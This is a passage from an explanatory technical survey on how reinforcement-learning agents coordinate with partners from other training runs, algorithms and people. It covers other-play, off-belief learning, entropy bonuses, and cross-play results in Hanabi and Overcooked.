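| Hunting | 1.21 / 1.04 | 1.27 / 1.07 | 1.02 / 0.64 | 1.59 / 1.33 |
| Overcooked | 63 / 0 | 41 / 0 | 86 / 11 | 121 / 31 |

PopGen had the highest average in every task, but its lead over CoMeDi in the landmark task and Overcooked was small compared with the variation between runs. In Overcooked, CoMeDi scored 141 and 112 with the two partners that only served soup, while PopGen scored 53 with each.

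The comparison with FCP is weak evidence against training with many seeds. FCP's pool came from four seeds rather than 32, and in Overcooked the agents trained from those seeds had hardly learned to serve soup. The test partners may also favour PopGen because, like PopGen's own partners, they are short programs with a single role, such as filling the pot and never serving.

A separate Overcooked experiment varied only the number of distinct programs in each agent's pool of eight training partners, from eight copies of one program to eight different programs. With one or two distinct programs, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst partner rose to as much as 39. The measured variety of the programs' descriptions stopped growing at about four distinct programs, probably because making soup involves only a few separate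 jobs.

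## Training rules that lead every seed to the same policy

In the lever game, self-play partners never pull the odd lever, so an agent that trains with a pool of them won't learn to pull it either, however large the pool is. For every run to choose the odd lever, the training rule itself has to change so that it no longer rewards an arbitrary choice.

### Other-play

Two self-play agents can settle on the fourth lever because both see the levers in the same order. Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, removes this shared order. It looks for the joint policy

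π* = arg max of the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ

where Φ is the set of the task's symmetries and φ(π²) is the second player's policy after relabelling. The agent still trains with its own teammate, but the relabelling scrambles the teammate's arbitrary choices.

In the lever game, a relabelling can move the fourth lever to any of nine places, so an agent that always pulls it matches its relabelled partner one time in nine and averages 0.11 points. No relabelling can move the odd lever, so pulling that one earns 0.9. In the cat/dog game with a 3-point penalty for removing the barrier, either code averages 0 because it scores 10 under one labelling and −10 under the other. Removing the barrier always earns 7.

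Hu and colleagues prove that a joint policy's other-play score equals the score of two players who each independently pick a random relabelled version of that policy. Agents trained separately by the same method are in much the same position if they break the symmetries differently.

Other-play needs only a small change to a self-play program:

1. At the start of each game, draw a random relabelling for each player separately.
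2. Translate everything a player observes into that player's labels.
3. Translate the player's chosen action back before carrying it out.
4. Update the policy as usual.

In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways of renaming the colours. The same card may look red to one player and blue to the other, so a hint that the first player gives as "red" is one the other receives as "blue". A code that gives red hints a special meaning stops working, and the agents have to find another way to coordinate.

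Other-play raised the average cross-play score of the SAD agents from 2.52 to 15.32. For the SAD agents that also learned to predict whether cards were playable, the average rose from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores fell by less than 0.05 points in both cases. Each pool of agents included four network architectures. Agents with the simplest networks worked together almost perfectly, but as the networks became more complex, different strategies appeared and cross-play scores fell.

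The size of the gain depends on the underlying learning method. When Muglich and colleagues added other-play to IPPO, again with all 120 colour relabellings, the cross-play score in Hanabi rose only from 4.02 to 8.61.

Other-play also needs someone to list the symmetries in advance. That is easy for Hanabi's colours, but Gessler and colleagues could not define one set of symmetries for all of OvercookedV2, because the symmetries depend on the kitchen. In their test kitchens they relabelled the ingredients that appear in recipes and left the others alone. Cross-play scores rose in all six kitchens, but in four of them only to between −11 and 4 points. In the simple Test-Time Protocol kitchen they rose from −81 to −3, so mixed pairs lost far fewer points but still scored below zero.

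Relabelling only removes conventions that depend on labels. The "play your fifth card" convention described earlier survived other-play.

### When other-play has several best policies

Even with a complete list of symmetries, separate runs can reach different policies that get the same score under other-play. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players each choose between two levers. In each round, they get 1 point for pulling the same lever and lose 1 point otherwise. After the first round, each player sees what the other did.

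The players can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can use that match to coordinate in the second round, because the relabelling stays the same for the whole game. They can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Either rule guarantees a second match, so each has an expected score of 0.5. But if one player repeats and the other switches after a first-round match, they are certain to miss in the second round, and their expected score is −0.5. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, separate runs of other-play learned the two rules about equally often.

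A third lever would remove this ambiguity, provided neither player has a special role. Players who pulled the same lever can be sure of matching again only by repeating it, because switching would leave them two levers to choose from. Players who pulled different levers can both move to the one neither pulled.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, rather than imperfect training, may explain why SAD with other-play still had a gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play. Ties can't be the whole explanation. The gap was only two points for agents that learned to predict playable cards, even though this prediction doesn't change which policies are best under other-play. Whether runs disagree evidently depends on the rest of the training program as well as on the number of best policies.

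Treutlein and colleagues also propose a way to break ties. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, up to 32 in the experiments, and uses a neural network to score the games they play. The network's weights are random but the same for every designer. The designer keeps the policy with the highest average score. To make the result independent of labels, the program relabels each game by order of appearance before scoring it, so that the first lever anyone pulls becomes 0 and the next new one becomes 1.

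This method brought cross-play close to the theoretical best in two small games, and Treutlein and colleagues prove that it is optimal for designers who share no labels. But they find it unsatisfactory because designers who all use the same random network have already made an arbitrary agreement, which other-play was supposed to make unnecessary. A shared preference for simple rules would be less arbitrary and could favour repeating over switching.

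Sometimes none of the tied policies is sensible. In the second small game, the two players have slightly different tasks, and the best other-play policies make one particular player change levers after a miss, though nothing about the game makes that player the natural one to move. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have both players choose at random, but random choice scores lower, so no tie-breaking rule can select it.

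### Learning the symmetries

Muglich and colleagues use a program to find expected return symmetries, which are relabellings of actions and observations that turn the best self-play policies into other policies that are just as good. These include every symmetry of the task and some other relabellings. In one of their examples, matching on the first action earns 1 point immediately and matching on the second earns 1 point a step later. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so it isn't a symmetry of the task, but it preserves the return.

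For Hanabi, each designer in the experiment followed these steps:

1. Train six self-play policies with different seeds and freeze them.
2. Choose a swap of two actions at random.
3. Train a network to translate observations so that the frozen policies still score well after the swap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 64 swaps, and keep the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score.
5. Train five new policies by other-play with those relabellings, and keep the one with the highest score.

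The objective in step 3 is

maximise the average of J(φ(π)) over the frozen policies π

with extra terms that favour relabellings that still work in combination and that cancel out when applied twice.

Five simulated designers did all this separately, without sharing policies or relabellings. Their agents averaged 23.74 points in self-play and 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 in cross-play for other-play with the 120 true colour symmetries. The learned relabellings probably help because they can swap quite different actions, such as a colour hint and a rank hint, so they also disrupt conventions that don't depend on which colour is which.

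The method depends on which frozen policies are used, since a relabelling that suits six particular policies may not suit others. It also considers only one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations. No such relabelling turns "repeat" into "switch" in the two-lever game, so the two rules remain equally good and incompatible.

### Off-belief learning

In the cat/dog game, Alice's use of the light and Bob's interpretation of it reinforce each other. Off-belief learning prevents this by having the agent interpret all past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, while expecting everyone to follow the new policy π₁ from now on.

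Suppose agent i has observed the history τⁱ, and τ is a full history of the game that would fit it. The agent values its position as

V(τⁱ) = average of V₁(τ), with each τ weighted by its probability given τⁱ if everyone had followed π₀

where V₁(τ) is the return that π₁ would earn from τ onwards. If Q is the value of an action calculated in this way, π₁ chooses the action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T). T is a positive number, and the lower it is, the more strongly π₁ prefers the best action.

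*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu et al.) proves that each choice of π₀ and T leads to exactly one policy π₁ in any game of limited length where players take turns. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. An agent's beliefs about hidden information depend only on π₀, so the last move has only one possible set of values and therefore one policy. That policy determines the values one move earlier, and so on back to the first move, so π₁ does not depend on where training began.

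In the original cat/dog game, if π₀ acts at random, the light carries no information about the pet, so Bob's best response to it is to bail out for 0.5. Alice gets 1 if she bails out. Removing the barrier loses 5 points, but she can then expect Bob to guess correctly for 10, for a total of 5. In Hu and colleagues' ten runs, every Alice removed the barrier and every pairing scored 5. An Alice who learned only to respond to a random Bob would have bailed out, because a random Bob can't use what he sees.

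Hanabi has too many histories to enumerate, so Hu and colleagues trained a network to guess a player's own hand from the game so far, assuming that π₀ had made all the moves. During training, the program samples a possible hand from this network, simulates the player's next action and the partner's reply with that hand, and learns from the result.

A policy that reads no meaning into its partner's choices misses useful information. To reintroduce some of it, Hu and colleagues repeated the procedure with the level-1 policy as the new π₀, then with level 2, and so on. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner hints helpfully, as a level-1 agent would. Since every run starts from the same point and takes the same steps, the runs should develop the same conventions. Five seeds gave these results in two-player Hanabi:

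| Level | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

Other-play with the same network scored 24.14 in self-play and 21.77 in cross-play. With three players, level-4 agents had a larger advantage over other-play agents, scoring 23.02 in cross-play compared with 17.36.

The gap between self-play and cross-play grew slightly with each level, from 0.07 to 0.34 points. In the cat/dog game, runs also began to differ at higher levels, although under the theorem they shouldn't. Hu and colleagues explain that some situations come up so rarely that the networks learn them poorly, and each level amplifies the previous level's errors.

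The proof does not cover games where players move at the same time. In a game with a single simultaneous move, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Designers can put the moves in order and hide the first player's move from the second player, who then assumes that the first player acted according to π₀. But the resulting policy may depend on the order, so the designers have to agree on which player moves first.

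### A bonus for randomness

A much simpler change to self-play can have a similar effect. PPO programs usually add a small reward for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are:

H = −(sum of π(a) × log π(a) over all actions a)

Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if every action is equally likely. The entropy coefficient, α, sets the weight of the entropy bonus.

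Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α. Above it, training has only one resting point (a joint policy at which the learning signal is zero) and reaches it from any starting policy. This policy is symmetry-equivariant because relabelling a resting point gives another resting point, so relabelling the only one must leave it unchanged.

The theorem applies only when the policy is a table with a separate logit for every action after every possible history, and training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered finite steps with gradients estimated from samples, which is closer to practice. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew it, though they still expect the claim to be true.

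The bonus must also reward randomness only in the current decision, as PPO's does. Some other methods reward agents for reaching situations where they can act randomly later. Suppose in the three-action game described earlier, matching on one of the two risky actions leads to an extra round with ten meaningless options. With such a bonus, agents would gain by matching to reach that round, so a larger coefficient would make them more likely to settle on one of the risky actions.

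### The threshold in the two-action game

The threshold is easy to find for the game in which two players get +2 for matching and −2 for missing. As before, x and y are the players' logits for action 1, and p and q are the corresponding probabilities. With the entropy bonus, the first player's gradient becomes

p(1 − p) × (4(2q − 1) − αx)

The first term inside the brackets pulls the player towards the partner's favourite action, and the second pulls x back to zero, where the player chooses evenly. At a resting point the two cancel. Since 2q − 1 = tanh(y/2), this means

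x = (4/α) × tanh(y/2)

y = (4/α) × tanh(x/2)

Unless z is zero, tanh(z) is closer to zero than z is. Therefore, unless x and y are both zero, x must be smaller in size than (2/α) × y, and y must be smaller in size than (2/α) × x. If α is 2 or more, each logit would have to be smaller in size than the other, which is impossible, so the only resting point is x = y = 0, where both players choose evenly.

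Below 2, there are also two resting points where the players favour the same action, and the even split is unstable:

| Entropy coefficient | Chance of the favoured action |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 97.9% |
| 1.5 | 88.8% |
| 1.8 | 76.3% |
| 2 or more | 50% (no favourite) |

The bonus prevents runs from reaching opposite conventions in this game, but it doesn't improve the average cross-play score, which is 0 with or without it. With a coefficient of 2, pairs that trained together also average 0.

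### Taking the most probable action

Strong entropy bonuses help more in games with a safe option. In the three-action game, where action 3 always earns 1 point, a similar calculation gives a threshold of about 1.10. Forkel and colleagues found experimentally that it lies between 1.0 and 1.2. With a coefficient of 1.2, each player chooses each of the two risky actions 28% of the time and the safe one 44%. A pair averages only about 0.69 points because both players often take a risky action.

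The randomness helps only during training, so Forkel and colleagues have the trained agents always take their most probable action. In this game, that is the safe action, and the score rises to 1 with a partner from any run.

This works because of a property of the resting point. Each action's logit there equals

Q/α − a constant

where Q is the return the agent can expect after taking the action, and the constant is the same for all actions available in that situation. The most probable action is therefore the one with the highest expected return, even if the agent takes it only slightly more often than the others. However, Q assumes that everyone, including the agent itself, will keep playing with the randomness of training.

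If two actions tie, the agent should choose each with equal probability. In practice, a network almost never gives them exactly equal probabilities, so taking the most probable action can bring back an arbitrary choice that the bonus had removed.

### High entropy in Hanabi

Hanabi agents use neural networks and sampled games, so the theorem does not apply to them. Forkel and colleagues nevertheless found that raising IPPO's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 almost eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi. When the trained agents took their most probable actions, they averaged 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play.

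The effect was greater in larger teams, whose cross-play scores had been 3.57 or lower with the weak bonus. The table also includes a second network, whose memory receives only information that all players can see:

| Players | Coefficient | Standard network: self-play | Cross-play | Public-memory network: self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.49 | 24.46 |
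| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 24.66 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 24.55 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 23.73 | 23.59 |

Researchers designed other-play, off-belief learning and several other algorithms partly because earlier papers had reported very poor cross-seed scores for standard methods such as IPPO. Those scores may well be right for the settings used, but they don't show that standard methods can't do better. With one setting changed, ordinary IPPO scored higher in two-player cross-play than the previous best specialised method, a refinement of off-belief learning that had reached 24.30.

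Researchers had rarely tried entropy bonuses this strong. The Overcooked papers that Forkel and colleagues know of used coefficients between 0.005 and 0.1, yet cross-play in some kitchens was still improving at 0.5. A new algorithm for coordinating with strangers should therefore be compared with a standard method whose entropy coefficient was tuned for cross-play. For example, Muglich and colleagues' learned symmetries look impressive next to IPPO's 4.02 but less so next to 24.45.

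The size of the improvement in the two-player game is uncertain, because Forkel and colleagues also report a separate set of four runs with a coefficient of 0.01 and apparently the same other settings. Those runs averaged 22.78 in cross-play rather than 15.45. With three or more players, the improvement is too large for such variation to explain.

The effect of relying on the critic, discussed earlier, also depends on the coefficient. At 0.05, relying slightly more on the critic lowered the average cross-play score from 24.48 to 16.18, although the second average is very uncertain. At 0.10, the score stayed above 24 after the same change, perhaps because a stronger bonus counteracts the critic's bias.

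### Where high entropy fails

A strong bonus prevents agents from breaking symmetries, but it also makes their partners unreliable during training, and some good policies need a reliable partner. Forkel and colleagues show this by changing the cost of removing the barrier in the cat/dog game from 3 to 8.

The threshold for this game is about 8.0 for either cost. With a coefficient of 8.3, a Bob who can see the pet guesses correctly only about 70% of the time. Otherwise he usually bails out but sometimes names the wrong pet, so showing him the pet is worth about 6.6 points rather than 10. If removing the barrier costs 3 points, Alice still expects 3.6 from removing it, more than the 1 point for bailing out. When both take their most probable actions, they score 7.

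If the penalty for removing the barrier is 8, Alice expects −1.4 from removing it, so she bails out and they score 1. They would have scored 2 if she had removed it, because after training Bob would have guessed correctly every time. Lowering the coefficient doesn't help, because Alice and Bob then go back to using the light, and different runs settle on different codes.

Another failure occurs in a three-action game where matching on action 1 or 2 pays 3 points, matching on action 3 pays 2, and failing to match pays nothing. The best symmetry-equivariant policy is to always choose action 3, which earns 2. But with a partner who chooses almost at random, actions 1 and 2 each earn about 1 point on average, and action 3 earns only about 0.67. The agents therefore learn to prefer actions 1 and 2 equally over action 3. If they choose evenly between actions 1 and 2 after training, they match half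 the time and average 1.5 points.

The lever game has the same structure. With a nearly random partner, the odd lever is slightly worse than the others, so a strong entropy bonus steers agents away from the only lever they could all agree on. Other-play finds that lever because it randomises only the labels, so the partner can still be fully reliable about anything the labels don't affect.

The same problem occurs in Yōkai, a larger game. Forkel and colleagues raised the coefficient until self-play and cross-play scores met, but at that level the agents could no longer learn to play effectively. Taking the most probable action, which had helped in Hanabi and Overcooked, didn't help here. A weaker bonus can still help when combined with other-play. Wolski and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.05 gave better self-play results than 0.01 with every kind of network they tried. Their other-play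 agents averaged about 4.9 points in Yōkai cross-play.

### Agreement at a lower score

A method can close the cross-play gap by making agents better with strangers or by making them worse with their own partners. These four results from Forkel and colleagues' tests in two-player Hanabi differ only in the entropy coefficient and in how far training relied on the critic:

| Entropy coefficient | Reliance on the critic | Self-play | Cross-play |
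|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Light | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.10 | Light | 24.14 | 24.13 |
| 0.05 | None for later rewards | 14.96 | 14.96 |
| 0.10 | None for later rewards | 10.07 | 10.07 |

Someone who looked only at the gap would rate all four equally, although the last agents score less than half as much as the first. The last agents may really agree across seeds, but on a poor way to play.

Learned symmetries had a similar effect in one OvercookedV2 kitchen, the simple version of Grounded Coordination. Muglich and colleagues' ordinary IPPO agents scored 162 in self-play and 7 in cross-play, while the agents trained with learned symmetries scored 28 and 16. The gap shrank by 92%, from 156 points to 12. Nearly all of that reduction came from a 135-point drop in self-play, since cross-play improved by only 9 points.

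Researchers should therefore report both scores. Cross-play matters most for agents that will work with partners they didn't train with, so 16 is better than 7. If agents will always work with their training partners, the second method would lose most of the score with no benefit.

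## What agreement between seeds leaves untested

IPPO agents trained with a strong entropy bonus averaged 24.45 points in two-player Hanabi with partners from other seeds, but those partners came from the same program, with the same kind of network, the same settings and the same way of turning cards into numbers. Any of these can lead separate runs to the same habits, which a person or another laboratory's agent would not necessarily share.

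Researchers can test for this by changing more than the seed:

| Test partner | What changes | What the partners still share |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | Random draws | Code, network, settings, data format, training method |
| Another implementation | Details of the code, network and settings | Training method, usually the data format |
| Another algorithm | The training method | Usually the simulator and data format |
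| A person | Almost everything | The rules of the game |

### When the program supplies the agreement

Bard and colleagues' Rainbow agents learned almost the same Hanabi strategy from every seed. The researchers suggest two causes, a very short memory and similar value estimates after early failures, and both are features of the program rather than of Hanabi. Because the runs were so alike, the researchers used one Rainbow agent to represent them all in teams with agents from their other learning method. Scores dropped sharply in those teams.

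Jeon and Kim's eleven Rainbow agents also mostly played alike. But when these agents were paired with six hand-written programs, the best pairing scored 7.29. The hand-written programs could play with partners other than copies of themselves. Of the 15 pairings of two different programs, 14 scored at least as well as the weaker program did with its own copy, and the other fell short by only 0.05 points. Those programs had many rules in common, so their agreement may also have come from shared design.

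Sometimes agents from different sources can't finish a game. Bard and colleagues paired some of their learned agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program, but SmartBot kept crashing because the agents made moves that it assumed no player would make. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the pairs then scored zero. The researchers left all the hand-written programs out of the mixed-team tests because none could connect directly to the simulator. Agents from different seeds never have this problem, because the same code translates their moves.

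### Rewriting the program

Ideally, several teams would each write their own version of a training method from its published description, and then pair their agents. This takes a lot of work, so Wolski and colleagues imitated it by changing details of one program. They used other-play on top of IPPO in Yōkai.

They started with three kinds of network and two entropy coefficients. They then varied details that are known to affect PPO, including:

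- how the learning rate changes during training
- how the program sets the initial weights
- whether it limits the size of certain updates
- how far training relies on the critic
- the number of hidden layers
- the discount factor

This gave 22 implementations with eight seeds each, or 176 policies. Half of the implementations fell below the self-play threshold described earlier, and the 11 that remained all used networks with memory.

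For two implementations k and m, the cross-implementation cross-play score is

XIXP(k, m) = 1/S² × (sum of XP(πₖᵢ, πₘⱼ) over all seeds i and j)

where S is the number of seeds for each implementation, πₖᵢ is the policy from seed i of implementation k, and XP is the average score of a mixed pair over both orders of play. With eight seeds, any two implementations have 64 such pairings.

Agents from different seeds of the same implementation averaged 4.89 points, with a 95% interval from 4.61 to 5.17. Agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, with an interval from 4.75 to 4.94. If the two averages were independent, the data would be consistent with a loss of up to about 0.33 points, or 7%, from changing the implementation. A larger loss looks unlikely, although the second interval may be a little too narrow because each policy is paired with ten other implementations.

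In one implementation, the choice of seed affected the results more than the code did. Three of its eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies. Someone who had trained only three of them, chosen at random, would have had an 18% chance of missing all the weak ones.

Wolski and colleagues point out that they tested only one game, one base algorithm and one method for coordinating with strangers. The same people also wrote the implementations, and they would naturally interpret other-play the same way each time. A separate team might encode the cards differently or list different symmetries for the game, and either choice could affect which conventions its agents learn.

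Results from Hanabi are less reassuring. Hu and colleagues had found that other-play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) also shuffled the colours, but SAD's score fell from 14.12 to 11.35, and the scores of two other learning methods fell too. Yu and colleagues did not pair their agents with Hu and colleagues' agents, and the two experiments differed in more than the code. But the results show that an engineer can't tell from a method's name how well its runs will agree.

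### Partners from other training methods

In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) collected 128 Hanabi agents from nine training methods and had every pair play 2,500 games, about 41 million in total. Most of the agents came from earlier papers. Independent Q-learning trains each agent to predict its own returns, and value decomposition adds the agents' predictions to estimate the team's return.

| Training method | Self-play | Other runs of the same method | Other methods |
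|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Value decomposition | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 |
| SAD with card prediction and other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| SAD with Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| SAD with card prediction and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |
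| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |

(Some runs of the same method also differ in network architecture.)

Any-Play is Lucas and Allen's own method. During training, one agent receives a random number and earns a bonus for playing in a way that reveals it. The other agent learns to guess the number and to play well with each style. Only the second agent is tested. It scores slightly lower in self-play, but with card prediction it scored highest with partners trained by other methods.

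Lucas and Allen report a correlation of only 0.24 between methods' cross-play scores across seeds and their scores with other methods. This low figure comes entirely from off-belief learning, which had the highest score across seeds and the lowest with other methods. Among the other eight methods, the correlation is about 0.95, so for them agreement between seeds was a very good guide to performance with other methods.

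The five off-belief agents worked together perfectly, but the other 123 agents in the pool had not learned the same policy. The off-belief agents averaged 1.0 point with partners trained by independent Q-learning, value decomposition or plain SAD, while the other methods Lucas and Allen tested this way averaged between 5.6 and 7.4.

However, 98 of the 123 agents that the off-belief agents played with used some form of SAD, so their pool is not a neutral sample of partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) used a broader pool that included hand-written programs and several levels of off-belief learning, and its level-4 off-belief agents averaged 13.5 with other agents. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that its new R3D2 agents did particularly well with off-belief partners. A score with "other algorithms" therefore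 means little unless the researchers list the algorithms.

Agents don't always coordinate worse with partners trained by a different algorithm than with partners from other runs of their own. In Lucas and Allen's table, agents trained with value decomposition or plain SAD did better with partners trained by other methods. Yu and colleagues also found this for value decomposition, where agents scored 9.97 with other methods and 7.70 with other runs of their own.

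How well an agent plays with a new partner seems to depend on how closely that partner's behaviour resembles the old partner's. Yu and colleagues paired 30 agents from three methods in all 900 combinations and counted how often each agent's training partner would have made the same move as the new one. The correlation between this similarity and the score was between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the method. The combinations include each agent with itself, which probably raises the figures somewhat. Agreement between seeds is useful evidence about an outside partner if that partner behaves like the other seeds, whatever program it came from.

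### Learning a new partner's habits

If an agent doesn't fit a new partner at first, it might learn to. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, let trained Hanabi agents keep learning while they played with partners whose policies stayed fixed. They measured each agent's "adaptation regret", the total number of points lost along the way:

R = T × C* − (sum of the scores in games 1 to T)

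where T is the number of games and C* is the best possible score with that partner, which they set to 25. If an agent averaged 5 points for its first 1,000 games and 20 from then on, its regret would be 20,000 after 1,000 games and would grow by 5 per game after that.

Off-belief agents again started badly with partners from other methods and needed millions of games to adapt. Independent Q-learning agents often adapted just as quickly, at least at first. With the most varied set of partners, both kinds of agent began with about the same score. The Q-learning agents were ahead after 20,000 games, and the off-belief agents overtook them after about 200,000. The off-belief agents had a slight advantage because one of the partners had learned by the same method.

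The researchers sped up adaptation by changing settings such as the batch size and the amount of stored experience. But even with careful tuning, no agent adapted well to a group of partners without thousands of games. At ten games a day, a person would need more than five years to play 20,000. These agents had no special training in adapting quickly, so the results apply only to ordinary learning methods.

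### Unfamiliar teammates in a chase

Agents trained only by self-play can sometimes cope with a very different teammate. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) used a simulation in which two drones chase moving targets and two observers help the drones see the targets. They trained one team with IPPO and another with a method that kept switching each agent between three learning algorithms. To test the teams, they replaced one member in each game with an agent trained by a fourth algorithm.

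| Training | With usual teammates | With an unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 125 | 129 |
| Rotating algorithms | 153 | 175 |

The IPPO team performed no worse on average with the unfamiliar teammate. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that agents that learn at the same time keep changing, which prevents each from depending too much on the others' habits. Learning at the same time can't be enough in general, because Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi agents also learned with IPPO and failed with partners from other seeds when the entropy bonus was weak. The chase may involve fewer arbitrary choices than Hanabi, since an observer that finds a target helps any drone nearby.

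LeRoy and Kolb also conclude that IPPO matched the more varied training, which is harder to accept. With an unfamiliar teammate, agents from the more varied training scored 35% higher than IPPO agents. The difference was not statistically significant, but the standard deviations were larger than the average scores, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. The study also used only one game and one new type of teammate.

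### Games with people

In their paper on other-play, Hu and colleagues tested bots with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with a self-play bot and one with an other-play bot, in random order, and knew nothing about how either worked. To reduce the effect of lucky deals, Hu and colleagues used each deck twice, once with each bot and with a different person each time.

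| | Self-play bot | Other-play bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 9.15 | 15.75 |
| Standard error | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| Games that ended in a third mistake | 85% | 45% |

The other-play bot did better on 15 decks and worse on three, with two ties.

The self-play bot scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed, so it had seemed quite good at working with unfamiliar partners, but it scored less than half that with humans. The other-play bot came from a pool that averaged 22.07 in cross-play, only about one point higher, even though the gap between the two bots was 6.6 points with human partners.

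Hu and colleagues used one agent of each kind, chosen for its high cross-play score, so the experiment compares two bots rather than two training methods. An agent from another seed might have done better or worse with the same people. The two bots also came from different training set-ups. Each person played only one game with each bot, which is not enough to learn its habits.

Bard and colleagues use a stricter scoring rule, under which a game scores zero after a third mistake. Under that rule, the self-play bot could have averaged at most 3.75, because 17 of its 20 games would have scored zero.

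### Programs that imitate people

Human testing is slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built programs to stand in for human Hanabi players. They started with 101,096 two-player games from an online platform and trained a network to predict each player's next move. The resulting clone imitated people well in familiar positions but often failed in unusual ones. The researchers therefore trained it further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human habits:

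loss = (1 − λ) × IPPO loss + λ × D(clone, proxy)

Here the "proxy" is the improved program, D measures how much its action probabilities differ from the clone's, and λ sets the balance between playing well and playing like a person. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 in self-play. They predicted a person's exact move 63% of the time, and the move was among their top four choices 95% of the time.

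Other researchers can't download the proxies. They must register an experiment in advance and then get 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to these particular partners. Dizdarević and colleagues tested several methods themselves:

| Method | Average with proxies | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
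| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| IPPO self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 |

The clone in this table learned from only 1,858 games, the amount of two-player data the researchers made public. Other-play's median score was much higher than its average because many games went well but others ended in a third mistake and scored zero.

Off-belief learning came first, though its agents had averaged only 5.2 with Lucas and Allen's pool. Human Hanabi conventions usually build on a hint's literal meaning, as does off-belief learning, so its agents may play better with people than with other self-play agents. If so, testing an agent with many other algorithms can underestimate how well it will do with people, just as testing across seeds can overestimate it.

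Each method played 1,000 games, but the ranking is less certain because the researchers trained IPPO and fictitious co-play with only one seed each. The experiments also came before Forkel and colleagues' high-entropy IPPO agents, so they don't show whether those agents' high cross-seed scores carry over to human-like partners.

The proxies may also behave less like people when a partner does something strange. They learned only from games played in a community that teaches its members a set of conventions, so the data can't show how those players would respond to an agent with completely different conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues say the real test of the proxies is to have people play with them, and leave that test to future work. Researchers have also paired language-model coding agents with bots that follow human conventions.

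A live experiment supports the idea of learning from human games. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two agents built from such data with experts who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The agents and experts all played with strangers under random usernames, and the agents waited before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they were AI. Both agents scored higher overall than the experts. The experts did better when their partner was another expert, though there were few games in each group.

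### Scores and preferences

People may not want to play with the agent that scores highest. After the Any-Play experiments, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Allen worked, said it was "still a hypothesis" that agents' scores with other algorithms indicate which agents people prefer. Siu and colleagues at the laboratory later tested this with 241 people and eight Hanabi agents, including an Any-Play agent and one that moved at random.

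They found that self-play and cross-play scores predicted people's preferences only weakly to moderately. The final score a person and an agent achieved together was also a weak predictor. People seemed to care more about whether an agent's moves made sense, and disliked moves that looked irrational, such as discarding a card the agent should have known was playable.

The results provide little evidence about agreement between seeds in particular, because only five of the eight agents had a cross-seed score. The others were hand-written programs or moved at random. Three of the five were different levels of off-belief learning, and all five scored between 21.2 and 23.9. With so few agents and such similar scores, even a strong relationship would be hard to detect.

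### Is agreement between seeds necessary?

Hu and colleagues came to regard high cross-play scores as necessary for playing well with people. This is a sensible rule for judging a training method not yet tested with people, but an individual agent can play well with people despite low cross-play scores.

Suppose a company trains cars for a country where everyone drives on the right, but the simulator doesn't include this rule. With method A, every run learns to drive on the left. With method B, half the runs learn to drive on the left and half on the right. Method A gets a perfect cross-seed score, but all its cars are dangerous. Method B's cars clash in half of their pairings, but half of its runs would be safe with local drivers. The company can pick out a safe run only if it can test the cars with local drivers.

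Some agents can also adapt to people but not to each other. The agents described earlier that copy their partner's last lever would fail a cross-seed test, because two of them keep swapping levers. They would still work well with people who have fixed habits.

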